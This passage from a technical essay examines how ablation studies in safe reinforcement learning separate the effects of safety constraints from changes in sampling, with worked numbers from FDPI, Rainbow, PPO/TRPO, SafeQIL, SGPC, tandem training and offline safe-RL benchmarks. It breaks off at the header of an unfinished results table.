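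Yang and colleagues describe what they call a safety paradox. As a policy gets safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from. The feasibility function becomes less accurate, and the policy may start making unsafe choices again. They support this with an upper bound on the relative error of F when estimated from K trial runs:

expected relative error ≤ |ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of N. They prove that under certain assumptions a safer policy has a larger variance in states far from a violation. By their formula for a simple random walk towards a hazard at a fixed distance, cutting the share of violating samples to a tenth raises the variance more than a thousandfold. A larger upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger error, however, so the theory needs the support of experiments.

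FDPI's remedy is a second policy, the dual policy, whose goal is to break the safety rule soon. Whenever the agent classifies more than 95% of recent actions as safe, the dual policy collects half of the new samples. A limit on the difference between the two policies keeps the dual policy near situations that the main policy might reach. In one plot, the main policy drives round the hazards while the dual policy cuts through them on a similar route.

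### Correcting for the extra violations

Half the new data now comes from a policy that seeks out danger, so unsafe states appear far more often than the main policy would meet them. FDPI corrects for this by importance sampling, which gives each sample a weight according to how likely the main policy was to produce it. For a step that the dual policy reached at time t, the weight is

w = Π_{s=0}^{t} π_main(a_s | x_s) / π_dual(a_s | x_s).

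If the main policy was half as likely as the dual policy to choose each of the four actions so far, the sample gets a weight of 1/16. The correction is meant to keep the balance of the main policy's own data while giving the learner more distinct examples of violations. It is approximate because many routes can lead to the same state, and the formula accounts for only one.

Products like this can shrink towards zero, so Yang and colleagues limit the difference between the policies. They cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at 5, which is a loose limit. At that limit, a typical step would multiply the weight by about e⁻⁵, or 0.007, and after three steps the sample would hardly count. The policies may have stayed much closer than that, but Yang and colleagues don't report the weights, so it is unclear how much the dual policy's data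 contributed to each update.

### How much did the dual policy add?

Yang and colleagues trained a version without the dual policy, called SAC-FPI. It has the same constraint rule and uses the same total number of samples as the full method, SAC-FDPI. This is a better test of sampling than any published for ESPO, because neither a different constraint nor a larger dataset can explain the result. These are average scores near the end of training on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, over five seeds and with a cost limit of zero:

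| Method | Goal cost | Goal return | Push cost | Push return | Hopper cost | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.55 | 3.8 | 5.17 | 1.9 | 508 | 1,337 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 14.7 | 2.27 | 14.5 | 84 | 1,585 |
| SAC-FPI | 0.61 | 26.5 | 0.78 | 19.1 | 2.23 | 2,948 |
| SAC-FDPI | 0.09 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 22.7 | 0.33 | 3,119 |

On the Goal task, the full method earned 22 points more than PPO-Lagrangian. The dual policy contributed none of this, since removing it slightly raised the return. Replacing PPO with SAC under a Lagrange multiplier added 11 points, and replacing the multiplier with the feasibility function added another 12. PPO was at a disadvantage because it can't reuse old data and every method had only 2 million steps.

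The dual policy's contribution was to reduce the cost from 0.61 to 0.09 unsafe steps per episode. On this task, the difference is much larger than the variation between seeds. On the Push task, the full method's cost of 0.44 has a standard deviation of 0.67, so the improvement there could be due to chance. The Hopper result is also uncertain, since SAC-FPI's cost of 2.23 has a standard deviation of 3.15.

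Measurements from the training runs support the explanation. Violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all of the 14 environments without the dual policy, and the share was about ten times as high in most of them with it. In the four environments where Yang and colleagues compared the feasibility function with the true values, its errors clustered more tightly around zero with the dual policy.

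The amount of dual data mattered too. When Yang and colleagues lowered the activation threshold from 98% to 90%, the dual policy ran more often and the average cost over eight environments fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of PPO's cost. At a 50% threshold, the average rose to 2%, almost entirely because of one task in which a car pushes a box. They suggest that the data had drifted too far from the main policy. Loosening the divergence limit from 5 to 10 raised the average cost from 0.3% to 6%, which fits that explanation.

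### Which runs would settle the rest?

Removing the dual policy removes both the extra violations and the importance weights. A run that kept the extra violations but dropped the weights would separate their effects. This would be easy to do, because SAC already learns from data collected by its older policies without importance weights.

Two alternatives to the dual policy are also worth testing. Prioritised replay would repeat the few stored violations more often. Yang and colleagues argue that this can't help much when violations are so rare, but they didn't try it. Testing a second policy that explores widely without aiming for hazards would show whether the agent needs violations in particular or just more varied data.

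They also did not add the dual policy to another safety method, such as SAC-Lagrangian. They argue that the paradox also affects the cost estimates that multiplier methods use, so the extra data should help there too. An ordinary SAC agent would probably be no safer with the same data, because it ignores cost. If so, nearly all of the cost reduction on the Goal task would be an interaction in the four-cell split, because the violations help only by making the feasibility function more accurate.

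FDPI adds safety violations during training by design, so it would do badly on any measure that counts them. Yang and colleagues intend it for simulators, where only the final policy has to be safe.

A stricter constraint might achieve something similar without the extra violations. When Yang and colleagues lowered the full method's feasibility threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the average cost fell from 0.3% of PPO's to practically zero, and the return fell by about 6%. They didn't try the lower threshold on SAC-FPI. If it reduced SAC-FPI's cost on the Goal task from 0.61 to 0.09 with a similar loss of return, the dual policy's advantage would be roughly that 6% of return.

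## What do removal, addition and factorial ablations each show?

Few safe learning papers run every combination of their components. The usual ablation starts from the full method and removes one component at a time. In the invented example from earlier, the return was 10 with neither change, 11 with only the safety mechanism, 15 with only the new sampling and 18 with both. Removing the mechanism lowers the return by 3 points, and removing the new sampling lowers it by 7. These losses sum to 10, although the total gain is 8, because both include the 2-point interaction.

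Adding each component alone to the baseline gives gains of 1 and 5. These sum to only 6 because testing the components separately leaves out their interaction.

Some papers add components one at a time and report the gain from each step. The gains always sum to 8 points, but the credit each component gets depends on the order. The mechanism gets 1 point if it is added first and 3 if it is added second, which leaves 7 or 5 for the sampling.

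Removal can also make useful components look unimportant. Suppose the return was 10 for the baseline, 17 with either component alone and 18 with both, because the two components do much the same job. Adding either one to the baseline would raise the return by 7 points, but removing either from the full method would lower it by only 1.

Removal measures what someone using the full method would lose by dropping a component, and addition measures what someone using the baseline would gain by adopting it. Neither shows how much of the 8 points a component "caused".

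### Overlapping components in Rainbow

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN, an algorithm that learns Atari games by estimating the value of each action. One of the six, double Q-learning, corrects a tendency to overestimate those values. In earlier work, it had raised DQN's median score from 79% of a human expert's to 117%. Removing it from Rainbow, which had a median score of 223%, made little difference to the median. Hessel and colleagues suspect this is because Rainbow keeps its value estimates between −10 and 10, which already limits overestimation. They add that double Q-learning might matter more if that range were wider.

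Prioritised replay is a sampling change that repeats surprising steps more often. It was one of the two components whose removal reduced performance most, and the full agent beat the version without it in 53 of 57 games.

The result of a removal can also depend on how long the agents train. Another component learns the distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. Removing it made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but after that the agent without it fell behind. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) trained agents for only 10 million frames, found no significant effect and left the component out.

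*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) tested removal and addition on nine smaller tasks. Adding a component to DQN sometimes lowered the score, and removing that component from Rainbow sometimes raised the score. Combining all the components still gave the best agent overall.

### Sharing out the interaction

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. The mechanism gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the sampling gets (5 + 7)/2 = 6, which sum to 8. *SaSi* (2025), a method for finding particles in electron microscope images, reports its ablation this way. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to hyperparameters, evaluating every subset of the changes between two configurations because switching settings one by one can miss interactions.

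The mechanism adds 1 point with standard sampling and 3 points with the new sampling. Each figure is a causal effect, since it comes from comparing training runs that differ in one component. Their average, 2 points, is harder to interpret because it isn't the effect under either scheme. It would be the right forecast only if both schemes were equally likely to be used. For an engineer who knows which scheme she will use, the figure for that scheme is the better forecast.

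The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to each component, a split that no further training run could confirm. It is useful when somebody has to divide a total among components, but it shouldn't replace the four original numbers.

### How much of PPO's lead came from its update rule?

The study of PPO and TRPO by Engstrom and colleagues, cited earlier as an example of a large interaction, is also a good model for separating safety mechanisms from sampling changes. PPO was thought to beat TRPO because it had a better way to keep each new policy close to the old one. TRPO limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, while PPO clips its objective, which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely than before.

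Engstrom and colleagues counted nine "code-level optimisations" in the standard PPO code that the TRPO baselines lacked. Besides reward scaling, these coding choices included normalising observations, setting the network's initial weights differently and lowering the learning rate during training.

Their first experiment was a full factorial on four of the nine optimisations. They trained PPO with all 16 combinations on two simulated walking tasks, with five seeds each, and chose the best learning rate for each combination. Three of the four (reward scaling, initial weights and the falling learning rate) had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward.

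The second experiment tested each update rule with all of the optimisations and with none of them. Each average covers at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Update rule | Optimisations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO-M | PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

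Engstrom and colleagues summarised this with two measures:

AAI = max(|PPO − TRPO+|, |PPO-M − TRPO|)

ACLI = max(|PPO − PPO-M|, |TRPO+ − TRPO|).

AAI measures the effect of changing the update rule, and ACLI measures the effect of adding the optimisations. AAI and ACLI were 242 and 557 on Walker2d, 99 and 421 on Hopper, and 224 and 444 on Humanoid. The initial "A" stands for "average", but both measures take the larger of two differences. They also drop the sign, which matters on Humanoid, where PPO's update rule did worse than TRPO's by 224 when both had the optimisations.

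The four cells give a fuller account. In this table, "added" refers to adding the component to TRPO, and "removed" refers to the loss from removing it from PPO.

| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Update rule: added / removed / Shapley | Optimisations: added / removed / Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | −56 / 242 / 93 | 259 / 557 / 408 |
| Hopper | 470 | 99 / 47 / 73 | 423 / 371 / 397 |
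| Humanoid | 220 | 88 / −224 / −68 | 444 / 132 / 288 |

The optimisations explain most of PPO's advantage, whichever way the gains are counted. Adding them to TRPO recovered more than half of PPO's lead on all three tasks, and on Humanoid the gain was twice that lead. With the optimisations on, the confidence intervals for the two update rules don't overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid, though a different rule does better on each. Engstrom and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the update rule had no significant effect once the optimisations were fixed.

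They also trained PPO without clipping and searched again for the best settings. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Its Walker2d score was 13% lower than full PPO's, so their description of the difference as small is fair only for Humanoid and perhaps Hopper.

The optimisations may have worked partly by changing how far the policy moved at each update. With the same clipping rule, the divergence between successive policies kept rising when the optimisations were off, but peaked halfway through training and then fell when they were on. These apparently minor changes had altered what clipping was supposed to control. A sampling change could similarly affect what a safety constraint is supposed to control, by altering how often the agent gets near the limit.

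### Did SafeQIL's constraint make it safer?

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduced SafeQIL for tasks where the agent can't observe the cost. SafeQIL learns from its own experience and from 40 safe runs recorded by a person. A classifier estimates whether each state resembles those in the recordings. If a state doesn't, SafeQIL subtracts a penalty and also limits the estimated value to that of a matched state from the recordings. This limit is called the constraint term.

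The ablation removed six parts of the method, one at a time, on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task. The figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeQIL | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 34.2 ± 2.7 |
| No constraint term | 4.3 ± 4.4 | 29.0 ± 14.0 |
| No matching by similarity | 3.7 ± 2.5 | 30.3 ± 19.1 |
| Value forced to equal the limit | −10.6 ± 7.8 | 15.5 ± 8.7 |
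| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 1.1 ± 0.9 | 45.0 ± 5.0 |
| No training on the recordings | −3.7 ± 1.0 | 8.4 ± 3.8 |
| No ordinary SAC term | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 15.4 ± 13.8 |

Removing the constraint term lowered the average cost by 5 points, so the ablation provides no evidence that the term makes the agent safer on average. It also doesn't show that the term makes the agent less safe, because there were only three seeds and the standard deviation was 14.

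Papadopoulos and Vouros instead emphasise the spread, and conclude that the constraint makes safety more consistent. They may be right, but if the two versions had the same spread and their costs followed a bell curve, two sets of three seeds would still differ this much in spread about 7% of the time. All six removals also gave a wider spread than the full method, so the full method's three seeds may have landed close together by chance.

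The penalty for unfamiliar states is better supported. It was the only component whose removal raised the average cost, and removing it also lowered the reward.

The row without training on the recordings is the closest to a sampling ablation, because this removal changes which experience the learner uses for one part of its update. The cost fell to 8.4, but the reward also fell, to below zero. A robot that hardly pursues its goal is less likely to enter a hazard. Judged by cost alone, this removal would look like an improvement, so an ablation needs to report both cost and reward.

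### A multiplier with little time to adapt

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a video model that predicts what the camera will see after each action. A separate network, the safety head, estimates the chance of touching an obstacle, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on this cost. The ablation used one task, moving a bowl to a plate, and every version of the method started with a weight of 0.3.

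The full method completed the task in 60% of tests and completed it without a collision in 48%. Without the adaptive multiplier, task success rose to 68% and safe success fell to 46%. The paper describes this as a trade-off between finishing the task and finishing it safely. Its per-task results are all even percentages, which suggests 50 tests per task. If the ablation also used 50 tests, safe success fell by one test and task success rose by four.

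The initial weight mattered much more. Starting the full method at 0.2 instead of 0.3 raised task success to 74% and safe success to 58%, while starting at 0.6 lowered them to 36% and 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the rule could lower the weight by at most 0.01 per update. In a run of 20 updates, a weight that started at 0.6 could not fall below 0.4.

Removing the safety head lowered safe success to 38%, which supports having some estimate of cost, though with only one task this drop too could be partly chance. The ablation doesn't show that an adaptive weight is better than a fixed one. A fair test would compare the best fixed weight with an adaptive weight given its best starting value. The full method in the ablation also differs from the version that produced the main results, which used a starting weight of 0.2.

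### A penalty that can't exist without its guide

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) extends two multiplier methods, SAC-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian. When the estimated cost of the policy's action is too high, a guide samples nearby actions in search of one with a lower estimated cost. A penalty then moves the policy towards the action the guide selects. The guide is used only during policy updates, so the robot always executes the policy's own action.

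The first ablation sets the weight on the whole guided objective to zero, which leaves plain SAC-Lagrangian. On the Ant task, the ablation's figures match that baseline's to the last decimal place, so it repeats the main comparison. That comparison is still a good one because the two methods share their networks and training settings, but it measures the combined effect of the guide and the penalty.

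A second ablation keeps the guide and drops the penalty. Together with the full method, these give three steps for the SAC version:

| Version | Ant reward | Ant cost | Walker2d reward | Walker2d cost | Goal reward | Goal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,331 | 22.1 | 917 | 26.4 | 20.5 | 22.4 |
| Guide only | 1,580 | 15.5 | 861 | 14.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Guide and penalty | 2,886 | 7.0 | 2,831 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 12.6 |

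On Walker2d, the guide alone accounted for half of the fall in cost, and the reward rose only when the penalty was added. With TD3 on the Ant task, the guide alone lowered the reward from 2,544 to 903 and raised the cost from 20 to 30. Results varied widely between test episodes, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the penalty clearly matters to the method.

Nobody can run the fourth cell, the penalty without the guide, because the penalty measures the distance to the guide's action. The components can be added in only one order, so a Shapley average over both orders can't be computed. The experiment can show what the guide adds to the baseline and what the penalty adds to the guide, but not what the penalty would do alone. SafeDojo's components have the same structure, since a multiplier needs a cost estimate to multiply.

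Liu and colleagues suggest that their method may work partly by keeping the policy in the safe region for longer, which would improve its value estimates there. The change in data would then mediate part of the method's effect. None of their ablations tests this, because each version learned from data its own policy collected.

### Retuning what is left

Designers usually tune the full method. If they remove a component without retuning the rest, the remaining settings may no longer suit the method, in which case part of the drop in performance is due to bad tuning. An untuned removal shows the effect of deleting the component and changing nothing else. To find out whether the method needs the component, the experimenter has to tune the reduced version as carefully as the full one.

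Engstrom and colleagues chose a new learning rate for each combination in their 16-cell experiment. Their four-cell experiment may have favoured TRPO+, because they searched for its best combination of optimisations but took PPO's from existing code. TRPO+ also used a different setting for estimating future rewards on Humanoid. The extra search may explain some of TRPO+'s 224-point lead over PPO there and some of the large negative interaction.

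Removing one component can also change the strength of another. SGPC's loss gives half weight each to the original objective and the guided one, which includes the penalty. When Liu and colleagues removed the original objective, they gave the guided one full weight, which doubled the penalty relative to the reward. The SAC version's average cost on Walker2d rose from 1.5 to 51.3, but the ablation can't separate the effect of removing the original objective from the effect of the stronger penalty.

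### How many combinations are enough?

A factorial ablation tests every combination of a method's components, so k components require 2^k versions. Two components need 4 versions, four need 16 and six need 64. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that the evidence for Rainbow, which has six components, took about 34,200 GPU hours, based on five five-day runs on each of 57 games. That covers only one version of the agent, so testing all 64 would take about 2.2 million hours. They recommend small tasks partly because of this computing time. Their slowest simple control task trained in under two hours on a CPU, so they could run each version 100 times.

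A fractional factorial runs a chosen subset of the cells. The saving has a price, because some effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose a designer adds a recurrent network to the invented example, and it does nothing at all. Of the eight possible combinations, the experimenter runs these four:

| Mechanism | New sampling | Recurrent network | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 10 |
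| yes | no | no | 11 |
| no | yes | no | 15 |
| yes | yes | yes | 18 |

The two runs with the network average 14 and the two without it average 13, so the useless network appears to add a point. That point is half of the interaction between the mechanism and the sampling. This subset of runs completely mixes the network's effect with that interaction, and more seeds wouldn't separate them.

Larger fractions reduce this problem. With six components, a well-chosen set of 32 cells separates all individual effects and pairwise interactions from one another, if interactions among four or more components are negligible. A set of 16 can separate the individual effects from the pairwise interactions, but mixes some pairwise interactions with each other.

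Factorial designs also use their runs efficiently. SafeQIL's ablation took 21 training runs and compared three runs with three others for each removal. A 32-cell design with one run per cell compares 16 runs with 16 others for every component. But the resulting effect is an average over all settings of the other components, including versions that barely learn. This average equals the Shapley value for two components but not for three or more, because the Shapley value then gives extra weight to the baseline and the full method.

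Bundling often takes the fewest runs when the question is only whether safety terms or sampling produced a gain. Engstrom and colleagues bundled all their optimisations together and needed four cells instead of hundreds. In SafeQIL, one bundle could hold the constraint term and the penalty for unfamiliar states, and the other could hold the training on recordings. Four cells with five seeds each would take 20 runs, one fewer than the published ablation.

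## Can the data be held fixed while the safety mechanism changes?

Training a constrained and an unconstrained learner on exactly the same data would separate the constraint's effect on learning from its effect on which data is collected. This is difficult because a deep reinforcement learning agent usually performs poorly when trained on data that another agent collected, even if both use the same algorithm.

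### Two learners, one stream of data

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) based its design on a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement, and only that one learned to see properly.

In tandem training, an active agent plays and learns as usual. A passive agent with the same algorithm and network architecture starts from different random weights, trains on the same batches in the same order, and plays only when the experimenters test it. (The name also refers to an unrelated method for language models, described in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which a trainable model and a frozen one take turns writing an answer.)

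Ostrovski and colleagues used Double DQN to train pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, the passive agent learned from data collected by the active agent. The active agent took 200 million steps, and both agents were tested for 500,000 steps after every million. The passive agent generally failed to learn well, although the same data was clearly good enough for the active agent. Halfway through training, the two agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of the states in the data, averaged over the games.

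A second version, the forked tandem, removes the difference in starting weights. The experimenters copy an agent partway through training. The original then stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy trains on the resulting data. Although the copy starts with a good policy and its data come from that same policy, its score collapsed soon after the split in all but the easiest games.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found the same problem with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. Across 31 tasks, tandem agents usually did worse than active ones. In a small maze, the active agent's final route passed through places that appeared a median of 650 times in the training data. The tandem agent moved through places that appeared a median of 37 times and never reached the goal.

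### Why the passive learner falls behind

Double DQN estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate for the next state, so one error can spread to many states. To test whether this caused the passive agent's lower scores, Ostrovski and colleagues gave it the active agent's estimates for the next state. The passive agent stopped overestimating values relative to the active agent, but its scores improved only a little. They concluded that this feedback worsens the problem but is not its main cause.

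The data matter more. An active agent rarely takes actions that it considers bad, so the passive agent sees few examples of them. If the passive agent overrates one of these actions, it can't try the action and correct its estimate. When the active agent took more random actions during training, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Extra training on the same batches made the passive agent worse, which rules out too little training as the explanation.

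The network also has to estimate the values of rare actions from those of common ones, and these estimates are often wrong. In one forked experiment, the copy learned to predict returns accurately for the actions in its data, yet a policy based on those predictions collapsed. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network, its estimates had much less room to differ, and it performed as well as the active agent.

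A small amount of the learner's own experience helps a lot. The passive Atari agent closed much of the gap when 10–20% of its data came from its own play, and the whole gap at 50%. Chen and colleagues found that about 10% was usually enough for DreamerV3.

### Crossing the data with the constraint

Nobody seems to have published a tandem experiment that tests a safety constraint, so the following design is a proposal. It needs algorithms that can learn from another agent's data, such as SAC and SAC-Lagrangian. The experimenter trains one active agent with each algorithm and records every step, including its reward and cost. Four passive learners then train on the recordings, one for each combination of data and learning rule.

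Suppose that learning passively takes 6 points off each of the invented returns used earlier (10, 11, 15 and 18):

| Passive learner | Data from the unconstrained agent | Data from the constrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 4 | 9 |
| With the constraint | 5 | 12 |

Comparing the two learners within a column gives the constraint's effect on learning from fixed data, which is 1 or 3 points depending on the dataset. These are the controlled direct effects defined earlier. Comparing the two datasets within a row gives the effect of the data under one learning rule, which is 5 or 7 points depending on the learner.

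Every cell needs its own passive learner, even those where data and learning rule match and an active agent already exists. If only two passive learners were trained, the constrained learner's 5 points on unconstrained data would be compared with the active agent's 10, and the constraint would appear to subtract 5 points when it actually adds 1.

All four learners also need new starting weights. An unconstrained learner that started from the unconstrained agent's weights and received the same batches would become a copy of that agent, with no passive disadvantage. Chen and colleagues found that even minor differences in starting weights lowered a tandem agent's score. Starting the constrained learner from the active agent's weights, as suggested earlier, gives Pearl's natural direct effect for that run, but the result includes whatever the learner loses by not collecting its own data.

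Even with four passive learners, the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because two of them train on data from an agent that shares their learning rule, so their policies probably stay closer to what the data cover. If this match is worth 1 point to each, it would account for the whole 2-point interaction in the table. It would also make the constraint's effect look 1 point smaller in the first column and 1 point larger in the second. These errors cancel in the average of the two columns, so I would trust that average more than the interaction.

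A dataset collected by a third agent that only explores would give neither learner this advantage. When Chen and colleagues tried such data, the tandem agents usually did about as well as the active agent that had collected it. But exploration may miss what the task requires. On two hard tasks, running with a four-legged robot and moving objects with an arm, agents learned much less from pure exploration than from data aimed at the task.

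In this design, a Lagrange multiplier should respond to the cost of the policy being trained. If the experimenter updates it from the recorded episodes of an unconstrained robot, with a cost of 97 against a limit of 25, then with the step size used earlier the multiplier rises by 0.72 at every update, whatever the passive learner does. After 1,000 updates, the weight on cost would be 720. The experimenter should test the passive policy regularly and update the multiplier from the cost in those tests, without adding the test episodes to the training data.

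There is a small precedent outside safety for changing the learner while keeping the data fixed. Ostrovski and colleagues trained QR-DQN, which learns the distribution of possible returns, on data from an active Double DQN agent. In some games QR-DQN learned much better from this data than a passive Double DQN did, and in others it learned worse.

### Intervening at random

A sham intervention is a less demanding control that also works with on-policy algorithms. Like a sham operation in a medical trial, it imitates the treatment but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. If a real filter overrides 400 of the first 1,000 steps and 50 of the last 1,000, the sham filter overrides the same number in each period, but picks the steps at random instead of checking for danger. It should draw its replacement actions from those the real filter used.

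Suppose the agent earns a return of 10 without a filter, 14 with the sham filter and 18 with the real one. Half of the gain then comes from being interrupted at that rate, perhaps because the replacement actions add exploration. The other half depends on intervening at the right moments. The run without a filter is essential because a random override can push a robot into a hazard. If the sham does harm in this way, a real filter would outperform it even if it contributed nothing.

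For early termination, the sham is the random stopping suggested earlier, and the learner should again add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. Without this estimate, the sham would change the objective as well as the sampling, because ending the episode with probability p at each step has the same effect on the learner's values as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p). With γ = 0.99 and an average episode of 250 steps, the new factor is about 0.986, and the agent effectively plans 72 steps ahead instead of 100.

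A sham filter doesn't hold the data fixed. The agent with the sham still enters hazards that the real filter would have prevented, so the difference between the two agents includes the effect of those extra unsafe states. Comparing against the sham does remove the part of the gain that any equally frequent interruption would have produced.

*RLIF* (2023), a method for learning from an expert who sometimes takes over, comes close to this design. In some of its experiments, the expert took over at random times, covering 30%, 50% or 85% of steps. In others, the expert was likely to take over when the expert's action looked sufficiently better than the learner's. But the expert acted skilfully even when the timing was random, so the random takeovers were more useful than a sham takeover should be.

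Results can depend heavily on how often a safety mechanism intervenes. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that tells a language model agent when to act, search for information or ask the user. Across five rules for when the controller should step in, the agent's score closely followed how often the controller overrode it. Comparing this controller with one that overrode the agent equally often but chose at random would show how much the learned choices added.

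### Reweighting the data

An experimenter who has two existing datasets can also try to make them comparable by weighting. Each step from state s gets the weight

w(s) = d*(s) / d_π(s),

where d_π is the state visitation distribution of the agent that collected the data and d* is a common distribution chosen for both. FDPI's importance weights, described earlier, correct for the choice of actions along a route, whereas these compare the states directly.

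Suppose the common distribution is the unconstrained robot's own:

| Part of the floor | Common distribution | Constrained robot's visits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 60% | 85% | 0.71 |
| Next to a hazard | 20% | 14% | 1.43 |
| Inside a hazard | 20% | 1% | 20 |

The few steps inside hazards now count twenty times each, which makes the result noisy. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

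n_eff = n / Σ_s d*(s)² / d_π(s),

where the sum divides n. For the constrained robot it is about 21% of n, so a million recorded steps are worth roughly 212,000.

If the constrained robot had never entered a hazard, the last weight would be 20% divided by zero. This violates the overlap assumption, which requires each dataset to contain every state that has weight in the common distribution. Reweighting cannot recover the missing states, because there are no steps to weight. The experimenter could leave hazards out of the common distribution, but the comparison would then omit the states where a constraint on hazards matters most.

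Safety filters cause this problem by design. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of simulated robots with a filter that prevented collisions. SAC agents trained this way collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed. One likely cause is that the training data contained almost no near-collisions. Another is the action aliasing described earlier, which can make SAC overrate unsafe actions.

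To solve this, they created the missing states artificially. They placed simulated robots close to obstacles or to one another, used the filter to generate a safe action, and trained the policy to imitate it. Policies that used only local sensing then had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes run without the filter. The guarantee on collision probability assumes that, for some constant C, the deployed robots enter any set of states at most C times as often as it appears in the training samples. The artificial states are meant to help satisfy this overlap assumption.

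Overlap has to hold for actions as well as states, as the Atari experiments showed. The weights also depend on how the experimenter describes a state. Two robots might spend the same amount of time within a metre of a hazard, one passing it slowly and the other driving straight at it. If the weights were based only on distance, the robots' data would count as equivalent. Weights computed over a whole run also don't reproduce the order in which the data arrived, whereas tandem training does.

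### When the dataset is fixed from the start

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a stored dataset without any new interaction. Every learner is passive and can use the same data, so comparing them doesn't require pairing a passive learner with an active one. The comparison doesn't measure how a constraint would have changed the data collected later, and its result applies only to that dataset.

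Liu, Guo and colleagues collected DSRL, the standard datasets for safe offline learning, for 38 simulated tasks (*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They trained several safe learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the recorded episodes, and thinned out those with similar returns and costs. More than 75,000 episodes remained, including both careful and reckless behavior.

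The simplest baseline, BC-All, uses behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions. BC-Safe does the same but uses only the episodes whose cost was within the limit. Its learning rule contains no constraint, so all its safety comes from a change in sampling, although that change uses the cost signal and is meant to improve safety.

The table covers the 23 tasks in the main published results and includes averages for the 15 from Safety-Gymnasium. It gives cost as a multiple of the cost limit. Each result is an average over three seeds and three cost limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, according to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

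| Method | Use of cost | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | none | 6 of 23 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| BC-Safe | selects episodes | 19 of 23 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| CDT | target given to the policy | 13 of 23 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| CPQ | penalised value estimates | 11 of 23 | 0.36 | 3.15 |
| BCQ-Lag | multiplier | 7 of 23 | 0.41 | 2.88 |
| BEAR-Lag | multiplier | 7 of 23 | 0.40 | 2.06 |
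| COptiDICE | constraint on estimated visitation | 7 of 23 | 0.23 | 1.54 |

Filtering the data cut the average cost by 74% and the reward by about a fifth, with the learning rule unchanged. None of the constraint-based methods met the cost limit on as many tasks as BC-Safe, which was trained on the filtered data. CDT, a transformer that receives a target return and a target cost, earned much more reward than BC-Safe. Liu and colleagues describe CDT as generally maintaining safety, but it exceeded the limit on 10 of 23 tasks.

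The multiplier methods have to estimate the cost of a policy that is never run. Liu and colleagues think this is why the resulting policies swing between too risky and too cautious. There is almost no penalty when the cost is underestimated, and too much when it is overestimated. New episodes would correct the estimate in online training, so these results shouldn't count against multipliers in general.

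A stricter test on 15 of the tasks, with a single limit of 20 or 25, favoured filtering even more. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) found that BC-Safe met the limit on 12 tasks, CDT on 5, CPQ on 4 and COptiDICE on 2. The paper also tested behaviour cloning on the same number of episodes as BC-Safe used, but chosen at random. This met the limit on only one task, so BC-Safe's advantage comes from which episodes it keeps rather than how many.

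The filter has to keep whole episodes. Cloning only the safe segments of episodes met the limit on only 2 of the 15 tasks. Weighting individual steps by how safe they were also failed on two of four navigation tasks at every setting tried, even with exact cost information. Haroon and Fleming explain that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and selecting or weighting parts of an episode breaks up that sequence. Weights that match state distributions have a different purpose, but they also act on single steps, so they could cause a similar problem.

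### Changing the data and the learner together

BC-Safe changes the data and CDT changes the learning rule, which leaves open what a constraint-based learner would do with filtered data. Haroon and Fleming tested this with a filter of their own. A network learned from comparisons of short clips which behaviour was safer, and they kept the episodes it scored highest. A statistical test on 200 labelled episodes limited to 10% the chance of approving a selection in which more than a quarter were unsafe. Four tasks passed, and their results come close to the crossed design (each cell gives return, then cost):

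| Task and cost limit | Cloning, all data | Cloning, selected data | CDT, all data | CDT, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
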